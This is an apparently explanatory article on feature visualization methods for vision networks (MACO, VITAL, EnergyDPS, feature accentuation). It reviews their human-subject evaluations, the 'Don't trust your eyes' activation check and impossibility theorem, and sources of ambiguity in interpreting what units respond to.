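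Each method has had at least one test with human participants, but none of the tests included people who saw only dataset examples:

| Method | What makes the images look natural | Tests with people | Group without images | Group with dataset examples only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | Frequencies as strong as in an average photograph | Covered photographs | Yes | No |
| VITAL | Activations distributed as in real photographs | Covered photographs, ratings, naming | No | No |
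| EnergyDPS | A diffusion model trained on photographs | Ratings and short descriptions | No | No |

The results can therefore show that one generator is better than another, but not that any of them is better than a dataset search.

### MACO

MACO, short for magnitude constrained optimization, builds on the Fourier method, in which the search adjusts waves instead of pixels. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its crests fall. MACO fixes all the magnitudes and searches only over the phases:

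$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(r\,e^{i\varphi}\big)$$

Here $\varphi$ contains the phases and $r$ the magnitudes, which are averages over a large set of photographs. $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the waves back into pixels, as before. Photographs contain little high-frequency detail, so an image with these magnitudes can't fill up with fine noise, even if that would raise the activation. Fixing the magnitudes also removes the need to choose and weight a penalty.

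Phases are more useful to search over than magnitudes because they determine where waves line up to form edges and shapes. Fel and colleagues cite experiments in which people were more sensitive to changes in phase than in magnitude. At each step, the method also adds a little random noise and crops the image to a random region that covers about a quarter of it on average.

Fixing the magnitudes gives every MACO image the same mixture of frequencies, which is a limitation because real photographs vary. A photograph of a zebra has more energy at the frequency of its stripes than an average photograph, and a photograph of clear sky has less fine detail. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that a picture may have to depart from the frequencies of natural images to reveal some of what a network has learned, including features it should not rely on.

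The constraints also reduce how strongly the images activate their units. In one test on the output units of a vision transformer, full MACO images had an average score of 5.1. The average rose to 8.2 when the researchers removed the transparency mask and the random crops, and to 11.7 when they also removed the added noise. The images became less natural as the scores rose, so a natural-looking image is not necessarily the one that activates the unit most strongly.

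The researchers tested MACO with 191 participants recruited online, using a version of the occlusion task. One group saw images made with the 2017 method, and another saw MACO images. A third saw MACO images with a transparency mask, which fades out areas that the search hardly affected, and a fourth saw no generated images. Everyone completed 57 trials, covering 19 output classes in three networks (VGG16, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer). The first three groups saw four generated images per trial.

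The odds of a correct answer were about twice as high with masked MACO images as with no images, and about 2.5 times as high with unmasked ones. Someone who would be right 60 percent of the time without images would be right about 75 percent of the time with masked images and about 79 percent with unmasked ones. Both versions were also significantly better than the 2017 images, which were not significantly better than no images. Masking the MACO images made no significant difference.

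The analysis left out 17 people who scored significantly below chance. Some of them may have misunderstood the question and chosen the wrong copy on purpose, in which case excluding them was reasonable. But misleading images could also push people below chance, and excluding those people would hide some of that effect.

A more serious limitation is that all the units were in the output layer, where each one stands for a class such as "peacock", "broccoli" or "computer mouse". A participant who recognizes a peacock in the generated images knows to choose the copy in which the peacock is more visible, so the task tests whether people can recognize an object. An inner unit may instead respond to part of an object, or to a texture that appears on many objects. In the 2021 experiment, the reference photographs rarely belonged to the same class as the query photograph, so recognizing a class would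 have helped much less.

The MACO study also shows how much the position of the squares matters. In a pilot with 42 people, Fel and colleagues placed the squares as in the 2021 experiment, and even participants who saw no generated images were right 83 percent of the time. One square hid the object and the other usually fell on the background, which made the answer easy to guess. For the main study, the researchers moved the second square onto another object or another part of the same object.

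### VITAL

VITAL looks for an image that produces the same pattern of activity in the network as real photographs do, whereas activation maximization looks for the image that activates a unit most. For an inner unit, VITAL starts from dataset examples. It cuts training photographs into patches and keeps the 50 that activate the unit most, with at most one patch from each photograph.

The method then compares the generated image with these patches in several layers of the network. For each channel, it sorts the activations at all positions from lowest to highest and compares the two sorted lists:

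$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\big(z_{(k)} - \bar r_{(k)}\big)^2$$

Here $n$ is the number of positions, $z_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th lowest activation for the generated image, and $\bar r_{(k)}$ is the average $k$-th lowest activation across the real patches. Gradient descent changes the image to minimize the sum of these differences over channels and layers, plus light penalties on total variation and large pixel values.

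For example, take a channel with four positions whose sorted activations for real patches average 0, 0, 1 and 5. An image with three copies of the pattern that most activates the channel might have activations of 0, 4, 5 and 5, for a difference of (0 + 16 + 16 + 0) / 4 = 8. An image with one copy could match the real patches exactly, for a difference of 0. VITAL therefore avoids the repeated eyes and heads that often fill images made by activation maximization. But sorting discards the positions, so the pattern can appear anywhere. Görgün and colleagues report that their images lose local detail and that complex arrangements, such as the parts of an ambulance, are difficult for all the methods they tried.

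Matching real patches brings back the problem that generated images were supposed to solve. If the patches that activate a beak detector all have grass behind the beak, the generated image will have grass too. To prevent this, the method multiplies each activation by a relevance score before sorting. It calculates the scores with layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts at the unit and works backward through the network, dividing the unit's activation among the earlier activations that contributed to it. Activations that come from the grass and contribute nothing to the beak detector should get scores near zero.

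Whether a VITAL image shows what causes a unit's response therefore depends on how accurate the relevance scores are. Activation maximization uses the unit's own response to determine what goes into the image, while VITAL takes candidate features from the top photographs and uses the scores to determine which to leave out.

The relevance scores can also make an image harder to recognize. Using them for the mushroom class "agaric" produced an image that focused on the cap, which was apparently what the network used. Görgün and colleagues point out that people also use other parts, such as the stem, to identify a mushroom. They describe a trade-off between images that people understand easily and images that reflect how the network works. Their standard method uses relevance scores for inner units but not for output classes.

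### Two studies of VITAL with people

In one study, 58 people rated how well images matched a class name, rated how well images for inner units matched photographs that activated those units, and described class images in their own words. VITAL did best on all three tasks. The researchers used a language model to measure how similar each description was to the correct class name, and the median similarity was more than 0.2 higher for VITAL than for MACO or DeepInversion, another method that uses statistics of real images.

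Naming is a harder test than rating, because participants have no class name to suggest what the image should show. But the naming task covered only classes, such as "espresso", and the standard method makes class images without relevance scores. The naming results show that people can recognize the subject of a VITAL image, but not whether everything in the image contributes to the network's response. The rating task covered inner units, but participants rated how closely each image resembled photographs that strongly activate the unit. VITAL copies statistics from such photographs, which gave it an advantage.

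The second study used covered photographs and is more relevant to causes. It had 42 participants, four output units and nine randomly chosen inner units of ResNet-50. For the inner units, the results were:

| Method | Correct answers | Average confidence (maximum 3) |
|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 95.2% | 2.43 |
| MACO | 88.9% | 2.14 |
| Fourier method | 87.3% | 2.05 |

These percentages fit 120, 112 and 110 correct answers out of 126 for each method, which would put VITAL eight answers ahead of MACO. If the answers were independent, that lead would be just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and VITAL's lead over the Fourier method would be just past it. With only nine units, one or two unusual units could also account for much of the difference.

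All three scores are far above the 68 percent that participants reached with generated images in 2021. The trials must have been easier, because the Fourier method is close to the one used then, so better images can't be the main reason. Without a group that saw no images, it is impossible to tell how much any of the pictures helped. People in the MACO pilot scored 83 percent without images, so even a score of 87 percent can reflect very little help from the pictures, though those trials involved output units and the figure may not apply here.

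The comparison may also have been unfavorable to the older methods. In a separate test on 90 inner units, Görgün and colleagues compared generated images with the 50 photographs that activated each unit most. On average, VITAL images activated the units slightly more than the photographs did, while MACO and Fourier images activated them less. But in Borowski's study of InceptionV1, generated images activated the units far more than photographs did. In Görgün's test of output classes, ResNet-50 assigned only 29 percent of MACO images and 21 percent of Fourier images to the class they were supposed to show. Fel and colleagues generated MACO images from a related network, ResNet50V2, and six other classifiers recognized between 82 and 97 percent of them. The networks differ, but better settings might have made the older methods more competitive.

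VITAL images also depend heavily on the reference photographs used to generate them. When the researchers added 20 photographs from other classes to the reference photographs for a class, ResNet-50 still recognized nearly all of the new images. But CLIP, a separate model trained to match images with captions, recognized 47 percent, down from 67 percent. The network's response to the class had not changed, so the drop came from the change in photographs.

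The most informative comparison for VITAL would be with its own reference patches. The method turns 50 real patches into one image, which is useful if the image makes clear what the patches have in common. But a person could also look at nine of the patches directly. In 2021, people who looked at nine whole photographs did about as well as those who looked at generated images.

### EnergyDPS

EnergyDPS relies on a diffusion model, which starts with random noise and removes it in many small steps until a realistic image remains. At each step, the method estimates what the finished image will look like, calculates how strongly that image would activate the unit, and adjusts the process to raise the activation. The goal is to draw images from this distribution:

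$$q(x) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}}{Z}$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probability of image $x$ under the diffusion model, $s(x)$ is the activation, and $\beta$ sets how much the activation counts. $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. When $\beta$ is zero, the method produces ordinary images of all kinds. As $\beta$ increases, images that activate the unit become more common. According to *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, this distribution is as close as possible to that of natural images for a given average activation.

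Staying close to natural images also means keeping their correlations. Suppose a unit has the same activation $a$ for every image of a bird, with or without a branch. Among the generated images of birds, the share with branches is:

$$\frac{p(\text{bird, branch})\,e^{\beta a}}{p(\text{bird, branch})\,e^{\beta a} + p(\text{bird, no branch})\,e^{\beta a}} = p(\text{branch} \mid \text{bird})$$

The factor $e^{\beta a}$ cancels, so branches are exactly as common in the generated images as in natural images of birds. If 80 percent of birds in natural images sit on branches, 80 percent of the generated birds will too, and all images in a set of four will include a branch about 41 percent of the time. The real method only approximates this distribution, but a better approximation more accurately reproduces things that accompany the cause of the response without contributing to it.

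EnergyDPS therefore loses the advantage that Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert claimed for generated images. It works more like a search through an unlimited supply of photographs, which is useful when a dataset contains few good examples. The paper also acknowledges that a preference for natural images may hide unnatural patterns that the network responds to.

Other influences on the generator can change the images just as much. In one demonstration, the researchers guided generation with both a text prompt and a feature's activation, and increased the prompt's influence across four images. The activation stayed between 16 and 18, but the content of the images changed greatly. A viewer who saw only the last image might attribute its content to the feature when much of it came from the prompt.

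The researchers tested EnergyDPS on features that a variant of a sparse autoencoder extracted from DINOv3, a vision model trained on unlabeled images. They adjusted each generation method so that its images activated the features about as strongly as the top four dataset examples did. This avoids the extreme activations that earlier generated images produced.

The four human raters gave EnergyDPS images an average of 2.92 out of 4 for how clearly they showed a shared concept. MACO scored 1.92, and DiffExplainer, which adjusts the prompt of a text-to-image model, scored 1.95. The raters' scores differed greatly. One gave EnergyDPS 2.90 and MACO 2.77, while another gave them 3.57 and 1.02. The raters' written descriptions were somewhat more consistent for EnergyDPS, which suggests people tended to see the same thing in its images.

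People can agree about what a set of images shows and still be wrong about what the feature responds to. Four clear pictures of birds on branches would probably get a high rating and similar descriptions from everyone, whether the feature responded to the birds or to the branches. The paper prints dataset examples beside some of the generated images, but the raters did not score the dataset examples, so it is unknown whether people would have found ordinary photographs clearer.

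## Checking a generated image against the unit's behavior on real inputs

Raters can agree about what a generated image shows even if the network processes that image quite differently from a photograph. Researchers can test for this without human participants by comparing the network's activations on the generated image with its activations on real images. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, recommended such a check for every new method of generating images. They also proved a theorem about how little anyone can infer from an image that maximizes a unit's activation, however good the method that produced it.

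### Comparing activations layer by layer

The check assumes that photographs of the same class activate similar units in the layers before the output. Nearly all photographs of airplanes show wings, for example, so a middle-layer unit that responds to wings should be active for most of them. A good generated image for "airplane" should activate that unit too. If the image activates the airplane output mainly through other units, it may reveal little about how the network recognizes real airplanes.

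Geirhos and colleagues applied the check to output units of InceptionV1, since each of these has a known class. It has four steps:

1. Generate several images for the output unit of a class.
2. Run these images through the network, along with photographs of the same class and of other classes, and record the activations in every layer.
3. In each layer, calculate how similar the activations are for two photographs of the same class, for two photographs of different classes, and for a generated image and a photograph of its class.
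4. Rescale the result for generated images, so that 0 means as similar as photographs of different classes and 1 means as similar as photographs of the same class.

The measure of similarity was Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two images rank a layer's neurons in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. If $s_{\text{gen}}$, $s_{\text{same}}$ and $s_{\text{diff}}$ are the average correlations in a layer for the three kinds of pair, the score for that layer is:

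$$\text{score} = \frac{s_{\text{gen}} - s_{\text{diff}}}{s_{\text{same}} - s_{\text{diff}}}$$

Suppose photographs of the same class have an average correlation of 0.40 in some layer, and photographs of different classes have an average of 0.30. If generated images and photographs of their class have an average correlation of 0.31, the score is (0.31 − 0.30) / (0.40 − 0.30) = 0.1.

Comparing all the validation photographs in all 138 layers and sublayers would have taken about 1,800 years. The researchers therefore picked ten classes at random, generated ten images for each, and compared a sample of the pairs. They left out photographs that the network misclassified.

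The scores were close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network, so in those layers a generated image for a class resembled photographs of that class about as little as photographs of other classes did. The scores rose only in the last third, and two other similarity measures gave the same result. Some rise near the end was inevitable, because the search had maximized an output unit and the last layers feed directly into it.

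### What a low score means

Geirhos and colleagues concluded that generated images do not explain how networks process natural images. This is a strong conclusion to draw from a correlation, and a low score could have other causes.

The generated images may have been less similar to photographs simply because they are unfamiliar to the network. After a reviewer raised this possibility, the researchers recalculated the two baselines with photographs from other datasets. ImageNet-V2 contains new photographs of the ImageNet classes, on which standard classifiers are 10 to 15 percent less accurate. NINCO contains only things outside those classes. Photographs of the same class in either dataset were still much more similar to each other than generated images were to ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. However, both photographs in each pair came from the same unfamiliar dataset,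 so they may have been unusual in the same way. Pairing an ImageNet-V2 photograph with an ImageNet photograph of the same class would have matched the original comparison more closely.

Because of the choice of zero point, a score of 0 doesn't show that a generated image lacks everything the network associates with its class. Any two photographs share some features, such as the usual mixture of smooth areas and edges, that generated images may lack. In the example above, suppose generated airplanes have a correlation of 0.30 with real airplanes and 0.20 with photographs of other things. Their score is 0, even though they share something with airplanes in particular. The published check would miss this because it doesn't compare generated images with photographs of other classes.

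A generated image can also score lower because it shows only what activates the unit, which is what supporters of the method want. Most photographs of airplanes include sky, which makes them more similar to each other. If only wings raise the activation, an image that shows only wings would be less similar to those photographs. The comparison also depends on position, since it matches neurons one by one across the whole image, and a wing on the left activates different neurons from a wing on the right. These effects could easily explain a score somewhat below 1, but they are less convincing as the whole explanation for scores near 0 in layers that respond to parts of objects.

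The result is therefore good evidence that images made with the 2017 method put most of the network into a different state than photographs of the class do. It is weaker evidence that the images contain nothing useful about the class. The result also comes from ten output units of one network, whereas most of the experiments with people concerned inner units. Inner units have no assigned class, so a researcher would first have to choose photographs for comparison.

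### Images that pass

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) applied the same kind of check to images that start from a photograph instead of random noise. The method exaggerates whatever in the photograph activates the unit, while a penalty keeps the image close to the original:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \big[a(x) - \lambda \lVert h(x) - h(x_0) \rVert\big]$$

Here $x_0$ is the photograph and $h$ lists the activations in an early layer, usually mixed3a. Measuring the distance in that layer rather than in pixels prevents faint patterns from spreading across the background.

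The researchers generated 1,751 such images, one from each correctly classified validation photograph in 50 random classes. Ordinary generated images did poorly on the check again. With a moderate penalty, the new images were more similar to photographs of their class than those photographs were to one another, so the researchers call them "supernatural." Without the penalty, they became more like ordinary generated images. With a very strong penalty, they did well in early layers but worse in later ones.

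Much of this success comes from the starting point. The comparison excluded each image's own source photograph, but the image still started as a photograph of the right class. An unchanged photograph would have scored about 1 without showing which of its parts mattered. Scores above 1 are more interesting because they suggest that the method strengthened features the network associates with the class.

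The same study tested a related set of images on people, using 50 inner units from mixed4e and nearly 300 participants. Participants saw an exaggerated photograph, the unit's top dataset example or no explanation, then chose which of two similar image patches activated the unit. The task was deliberately hard, because the photograph being explained activated the unit strongly but was unlike the top example. Average accuracy was 58.4 percent with the exaggerated photograph, 55.9 percent with the dataset example and 50.3 percent with neither. The researchers report that the exaggerated photographs were significantly better (p = 0.021), but the lead over a single dataset example is only 2.5 points, and each average has a standard error of about 5. Images that a network processes much as it processes photographs may still help people only slightly.

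Generated images that pass the check can also be misleading. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network trained on photographs in which every cow stands on grass. Suppose one of its units responds only to grass, and the generated image for that unit shows a realistic cow in a field. The image would pass the check, since the network would process it like a photograph of a cow, but a viewer would probably conclude that the unit responds to cows. The researchers therefore describe passing their check as necessary but not sufficient. It may not even be necessary for an image that isolates one cause of the unit's response, since such an image may have to look unlike a photograph.

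Checking only the last layers would be a much weaker test. In *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (2026), researchers added sparse marks to a white canvas until an image encoder, a network that summarizes an image as a list of numbers, produced a summary very similar to a real photograph's. When they gradually blended the marked canvas into the photograph, the similarity often dropped sharply before it recovered. The encoder seems to have processed the two images differently even though it gave them similar summaries.

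Görgün and colleagues compared generated images with photographs of five dog breeds in the next-to-last layer of ResNet-50. On a two-dimensional map of the activations, the photographs formed a cluster for each breed. Images made with the Fourier method fell at one point away from all the photographs, while VITAL's images fell in the middle of the right clusters. DeepInversion's images were also in the right clusters, even though the dogs in them were hard to recognize. VITAL's result is not surprising, because the method matches the activations of real images in several layers, so this check is a weaker test of VITAL than of a method that doesn't match activations directly.

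### What the extremes leave open

A better generator might pass the check, but Geirhos and colleagues argue that with any generator, maximizing a unit's activation can't establish how the unit responds to other images. A unit is a mathematical function of the image, and the location of a function's maximum doesn't determine its values elsewhere.

Take two units that each respond to a single number $x$ between 0 and 1, which could be how closely an image resembles a perfect feather. One unit's activation is $f(x) = x$ and the other's is $g(x) = x^{20}$. Both have their minimum of 0 at $x = 0$ and their maximum of 1 at $x = 1$, so the generated images for the two units are identical. In between, the units behave very differently:

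| $x$ | $f(x) = x$ | $g(x) = x^{20}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.000001 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.12 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.36 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first unit responds to anything somewhat like a feather, and the second responds only to a nearly perfect one. Someone predicting the activation at $x = 0.9$ from the generated images can't tell whether it is 0.9, near the maximum, or 0.12, near the minimum. Any guess will be wrong by at least 0.39 for one of the two units.

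The general theorem gives the viewer more than a real generated image does. The viewer knows the exact image with the lowest activation, the exact image with the highest, and both activations, $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$. Someone who ignores the images and always guesses the midpoint, $(f_{\min} + f_{\max})/2$, is never wrong by more than half the range. The researchers proved that no other way of using the images can guarantee a smaller error. For every unit and every method of prediction, there is another unit with the same extremes for which the prediction is wrong by at least this much on some image:

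$$\max_x \big|f'(x) - \hat f(x)\big| \;\ge\; \frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}$$

Here $f'$ is the other unit and $\hat f$ is the prediction.

The proof uses two functions. The first stays at 0 until $x = 0.5$ and then rises in a straight line to 1. The second rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 by $x = 0.5$ and stays there. Both are lowest at $x = 0$ and highest at $x = 1$, but at $x = 0.5$ the first is 0 and the second is 1. A prediction of $p$ for that point is wrong by $p$ for the first function and by $1 - p$ for the second, so at least one of the errors is 0.5 or more.

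### Which functions escape

If the viewer knows something else about the unit, the extremes might be more informative. Geirhos and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis for several kinds of function:

| What the viewer knows about the function | Can the extremes predict its other values? | Can they show whether a value is nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or that it is a neural network | No | No |
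| It consists of straight pieces, or never changes direction, or is convex | No | No |
| It can't change faster than a known rate | No | Only if the rate is low |
| It is affine (a weighted sum plus a constant) with several inputs | Not in general | Not in general |
| It is affine with one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

A convex function never rises above the straight line between two of its points. For such functions, the proven lower bound on the error is only a quarter of the range instead of half. But convexity may not reduce the error that much. Both $x$ and $x^{20}$ are convex, and near $x = 0.85$ they differ by 0.81, so any prediction there is wrong by at least 0.4 for one of them. Replacing 20 with a higher power brings this error as close to 0.5 as desired.

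Images that maximize or minimize a unit's activation can be ambiguous even if the activation is an affine function of two inputs. Consider an image of two pixels with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). One unit's activation is $x_1$ and another's is $1 - x_2$. An image with a white first pixel and a black second pixel gives both units their maximum, and the reverse image gives both their minimum. A viewer who sees only these two images can't tell whether a unit responds to the first pixel being bright or the second being dark. An image with two white pixels distinguishes the units, because the first has an activation of 1 and the second 0.

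For affine functions, replacing the fixed pixel limits with a suitable penalty removes this ambiguity. In the three-pixel example, the penalized search ended at (3, −1, 0), which are the unit's weights. Units deep in a network are not affine, so their images can't be read this way.

Still, units that are closer to affine might be easier to understand. The researchers tested this on 84 InceptionV1 units that people had been scored on in the nine-network study. For each unit, they started gradient ascent from 20 strongly activating photographs and measured how much the gradient changed direction from one step to the next. People scored higher on units whose gradient turned less at the start (rank correlation −0.36, p = 0.001). The relationship was weaker over all 512 steps, and a different measure of linearity showed no relationship (0.02). The researchers describe the evidence as very preliminary.

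### Worst cases and trained networks

The theorem is correct, but it concerns what a viewer can guarantee, and people seldom need a guarantee. Participants in Borowski's experiments used generated images to pick the right photograph well over half the time, so the images have some practical use. Geirhos and colleagues see no contradiction between this result and the theorem. A person's way of reading the images may work for the units in the experiment, but for each unit where it works, there is another with the same extremes where it fails, and the person can't know which of the two a new unit resembles.

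This reply would be more worrying if both units were equally likely to occur, but training does not choose at random among all possible functions. The researchers' examples are very simple, so training could presumably produce them, but nobody knows how often it does, and the researchers leave that question open. Their theorem about trained networks doesn't settle it, because it allows the misleading alternative to have been trained on entirely different data. It therefore doesn't account for what someone may know about the training data, such as that the network was trained on ImageNet.

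The size of the error also depends on the single worst image, so a viewer could correctly predict a unit's response to nearly every photograph and still have the largest possible error because of one strange input. This matters a great deal for a safety guarantee but much less for a rough description of what the unit does.

But some evidence from ordinary networks fits the theorem well. In the nine-network study, accuracy with generated images fell almost to chance when the query photographs were less extreme. We would expect this if the images show where a unit's response peaks but not how quickly it falls off.

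*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* gives another reason to expect generated images to mislead in ordinary cases. In high dimensions, the best point can be unlike almost every typical one. Suppose that each of the 150,528 numbers in a 224 × 224 color image is drawn independently from a bell curve centered on middle gray. The most probable image is plain gray, but almost every image drawn this way looks like noise. An image that maximizes a unit's activation may be just as unrepresentative of the images that usually activate it. EnergyDPS is meant to avoid this by drawing many images instead of searching for the best one.

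### The same limit for dataset examples

Dataset examples pass the layer-by-layer check automatically because they are real images, but the theorem still applies to them. Geirhos and colleagues point out that two simple functions can share their five or ten highest points and still behave very differently near those points.

For example, suppose that a dataset's top three photographs for the feather units have $x$ values of 1, 0.99 and 0.98. Both units rank them in the same order, so a page showing only the photographs would look the same for both. Printing the activations would reveal the difference, since they are 1, 0.99 and 0.98 for the first unit and 1, 0.82 and 0.67 for the second. Adding a photograph at $x = 0.9$, with its activation, would make the difference clearer.

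Dataset examples therefore have a practical advantage that the theorem does not cover. Each photograph from the middle or bottom of the ranking shows the unit's response to another input. No finite number of photographs determines the whole function, but a few dozen from across the range rule out many more possible functions than the top nine do.

If a researcher draws photographs at random from all those that activate the unit above a cutoff, most will usually be only just above it, because moderately high activations are more common than very high ones. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* calls this boundary bias and warns that a small change in the cutoff can replace many of the examples. Taking an equal number of photographs from each part of the activation range avoids the problem.

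### Exploring and confirming

Geirhos and colleagues recommend generated images for exploratory but not confirmatory work. In exploratory work, a researcher looks for ideas about what a unit might respond to. A wrong idea wastes only some time, because later tests will probably show that it is wrong. In confirmatory work, the researcher already has an idea and wants evidence that it is right. A conference poster by Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues makes the same distinction and describes generating hypotheses as the best use of the method.

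For example, a researcher might assume from a unit's top photographs that it responds to birds, then see a generated image that consists entirely of feathers. The image is a good reason to check how the unit responds to photographs of feather dusters and of birds whose feathers are hidden, but it isn't enough to report that the unit detects feathers. It gives even less support for reporting that the unit responds to nothing else, because a generated image contains no information about the weaker responses that this claim would have to rule out.

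A generated image can still be useful because it doesn't depend on which photographs the researcher chose. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) recommends generated images as a defense against confirmation bias, the tendency to notice only what supports an existing belief. This fits the advice to use them for exploration, as long as a researcher who sees a surprising image runs a new test rather than simply replacing one belief with another.

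The advice also departs less from earlier practice than the paper's title suggests. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had written in 2017 that generated images would never give a satisfactory understanding by themselves, and Geirhos and colleagues likewise recommend combining them with dataset examples and other methods. Even when the two are combined, someone who controls a network can deliberately make either kind of picture misleading. If the person who trained the network has a reason to hide what it does, an outside reviewer should test its behavior directly instead of relying on pictures.

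## Why one picture supports several interpretations

A picture can be accurate and still fit several descriptions of what a unit responds to. Two common reasons are that some features occur together and that every object contains parts and textures. What excites a unit strongly can also differ from what excites it moderately, and a regularizer can add things to a generated image. The unit may also have several facets, or respond to unrelated things. Some of these problems affect photographs more and others affect generated images more, so comparing the two can rule out interpretations that one kind of picture would leave open.

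### From dog heads to fur

In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert first generated a single image for one unit. It contained eyes, and its edges all curved downward, so a viewer might infer that the unit responds to the top of a dog's head. They then used the diversity term to generate several images at once. Some of these had no eyes, and one had edges that curved upward. They concluded that the unit responds mostly to the texture of fur, and the dataset examples broadly supported this. One showed a spoon whose texture and color were close enough to dog fur to activate the unit.

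An image without eyes that still activates the unit is good evidence that eyes aren't necessary. The presence of eyes in an image is much weaker evidence that they matter, because the search may have added them for some other reason. The spoon counts against any interpretation that requires a dog, but it resembled fur in both color and texture, so it doesn't show which of the two the unit responds to.

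Suppose that the dogs in the unit's top photographs were all brown. At least five interpretations would then fit, and four new images would be enough to tell them apart:

| New image | Top of a dog's head | Dog fur | Fur-like texture, any color | Brown color | Brown, fur-like texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown dog's flank, close up | Low | High | High | High | High |
| Shaggy brown rug | Low | Low | High | High | High |
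| Shaggy white rug | Low | Low | High | Low | Low |
| Smooth brown leather bag | Low | Low | Low | High | Low |

Each column gives the activations that one interpretation predicts. Any two columns differ in at least one row, so at least one image separates each pair of interpretations. For example, the flank separates "top of a dog's head" from "dog fur", and the white rug separates the two interpretations that involve fur-like texture. Another photograph of a brown dog's face would not separate any of them, since all five predict a high activation for it. A real unit might respond moderately to the white rug, which would suggest that both texture and color contribute.

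### Features that occur together

Photographs have this problem more because they also show whatever usually accompanies the cause of a response. Görgün and colleagues give the example of a ResNet-50 unit that detects an animal's ear. For a photograph that strongly activated this unit, one channel in an earlier layer was active at the ears and another in the background. Only the activity at the ears was relevant to the unit, according to the scores that VITAL uses to filter its images.

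A network can, however, learn to use things that merely accompany an object, so they can't all be dismissed. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) generated images for the "fishing reel" output of a classifier, starting from photographs instead of random pixels. When they started from a photograph of a fish on grass, the process added more fish but no reels. Fish therefore seem to raise the score for "fishing reel", at least when the image already contains a fish. Görgün's group similarly found that the pineapple class relied on a unit for groups of fruit, which they attribute to the many training photographs that show pineapples in such groups.

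Someone looking at photographs may therefore attribute the unit's response partly to background that has no effect, while someone looking at a generated image may wrongly dismiss the fish as an artifact. Testing the unit on photographs of a fish without a reel and a reel without a fish would help to show which of them it responds to.

### Texture, part or whole object

A photograph of a dog also shows a dog's head, an ear and fur, so a unit illustrated by nine photographs of dogs could be responding to any of the four. Generated images can narrow the choice, as they did for the fur unit, but they often repeat fragments of an object across the picture. This may suggest that a unit responds only to local details when it also responds to their arrangement.

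Ambiguous images have misled researchers about whole networks. According to Nguyen and colleagues, unrecognizable generated images had led scientists to conclude that classifiers learn a few distinctive colors or textures for each class and ignore an object's overall structure. Their 2016 images showed more complete objects in suitable settings, which suggested that classifiers do learn overall structure. Some of the structure in these images could have come from the starting images, which were averages of real photographs. But the generated objects often didn't follow the outlines in these averages and appeared at a different size, so they weren't simply copied.

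Cutting a photograph into tiles and shuffling them can test whether a channel responds to a texture, a part or a whole object. A channel that responds to texture should respond about as strongly as before, apart from any effect of the new edges. A channel that responds to a part should still respond if one tile contains the entire part, while a channel that responds to the whole object should respond much less.

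The right level of generality may also depend on the network's size. Cammarata trained improved versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes. Smaller versions had units for broad categories, such as cars in general, and larger ones had separate units for specific kinds of car. Nine photographs of sports cars would fit either kind of unit, so a researcher would also need to check how the unit responds to vans and sedans.

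### Strong and moderate responses

This problem is worse for generated images because they usually show only an extreme of a unit's activation, whereas a researcher can choose photographs from anywhere in the ranking. A page of the top nine photographs has nearly the same weakness. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) reports that, in a model trained on images and captions, what some neurons respond to changes abruptly between medium and strong activations.

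Cammarata describes a language-model neuron that responds strongly to Donald Trump and weakly to MAGA hats and people associated with him. "Trump" and "Trump and things connected with him" both fit the strongest examples, but only the second predicts a response to the hat alone. Both descriptions could be useful, because the narrower one describes the strongest responses and the broader one also covers some weaker ones.

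### Artifacts of the regularizer

Generated images, unlike dataset examples, can contain features that come from the search that produced them rather than from what the unit responds to. For example, generated images for the class "beacon" often contain many lighthouses, although a typical photograph in the class contains one. The unit may respond more strongly to several lighthouses, or repeated fragments may be easy for the search to produce.

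Nguyen and colleagues reduced the repetition with a method they call center-biased regularization. It first smooths the image heavily, which tends to produce one blurry object, and then sharpens the image while changing the center more than the edges. The resulting images contain fewer duplicates, but the number and position of the objects partly reflect the method.

The starting image can have a similar effect. For the class "milk can", center-biased regularization produced a single can with no real setting. When the search started from an average of 15 milk can photographs, it turned a blurry brown surface in that average into a table. The unit may respond to tables, or the brown surface may have made a table easy to draw. Running the search from several starting images with different regularizers would help, since anything that appears every time is more likely to come from the unit. However,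 two regularizers can share a bias, so comparing the unit's responses to real milk cans on and off tables would be a better test.

### Several facets

A unit for "grocery store" has to respond to rows of fruit, a cashier at work and a storefront seen from the parking lot. A single generated image may show only one of these facets or an incoherent mixture of them. This is less of a problem with dataset photographs because they can show each facet intact, although the nine that activate the unit most may all show the same facet.

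Neurons in the brain can also have several facets. Nguyen and colleagues mention a human neuron that responded both to pictures of the actress Halle Berry in costume and to her printed name.

Their method, multifaceted feature visualization, generates a separate image for each facet. They tested it on a version of AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier with eight layers. For an output unit, it works as follows:

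1. Collect the roughly 1,300 training photographs of the unit's class.
2. Run them through the network and record the activations in the next-to-last layer, which has 4,096 units.
3. Reduce each list of 4,096 numbers to 50 with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the images vary most.
4. Reduce the 50 numbers to two with t-SNE, which places similar images near each other on a map.
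5. Divide the map into ten clusters with k-means, which assigns each image to the nearest of ten centers.
6. Average the 15 photographs nearest the center of each cluster.
7. Run gradient ascent from each average image.

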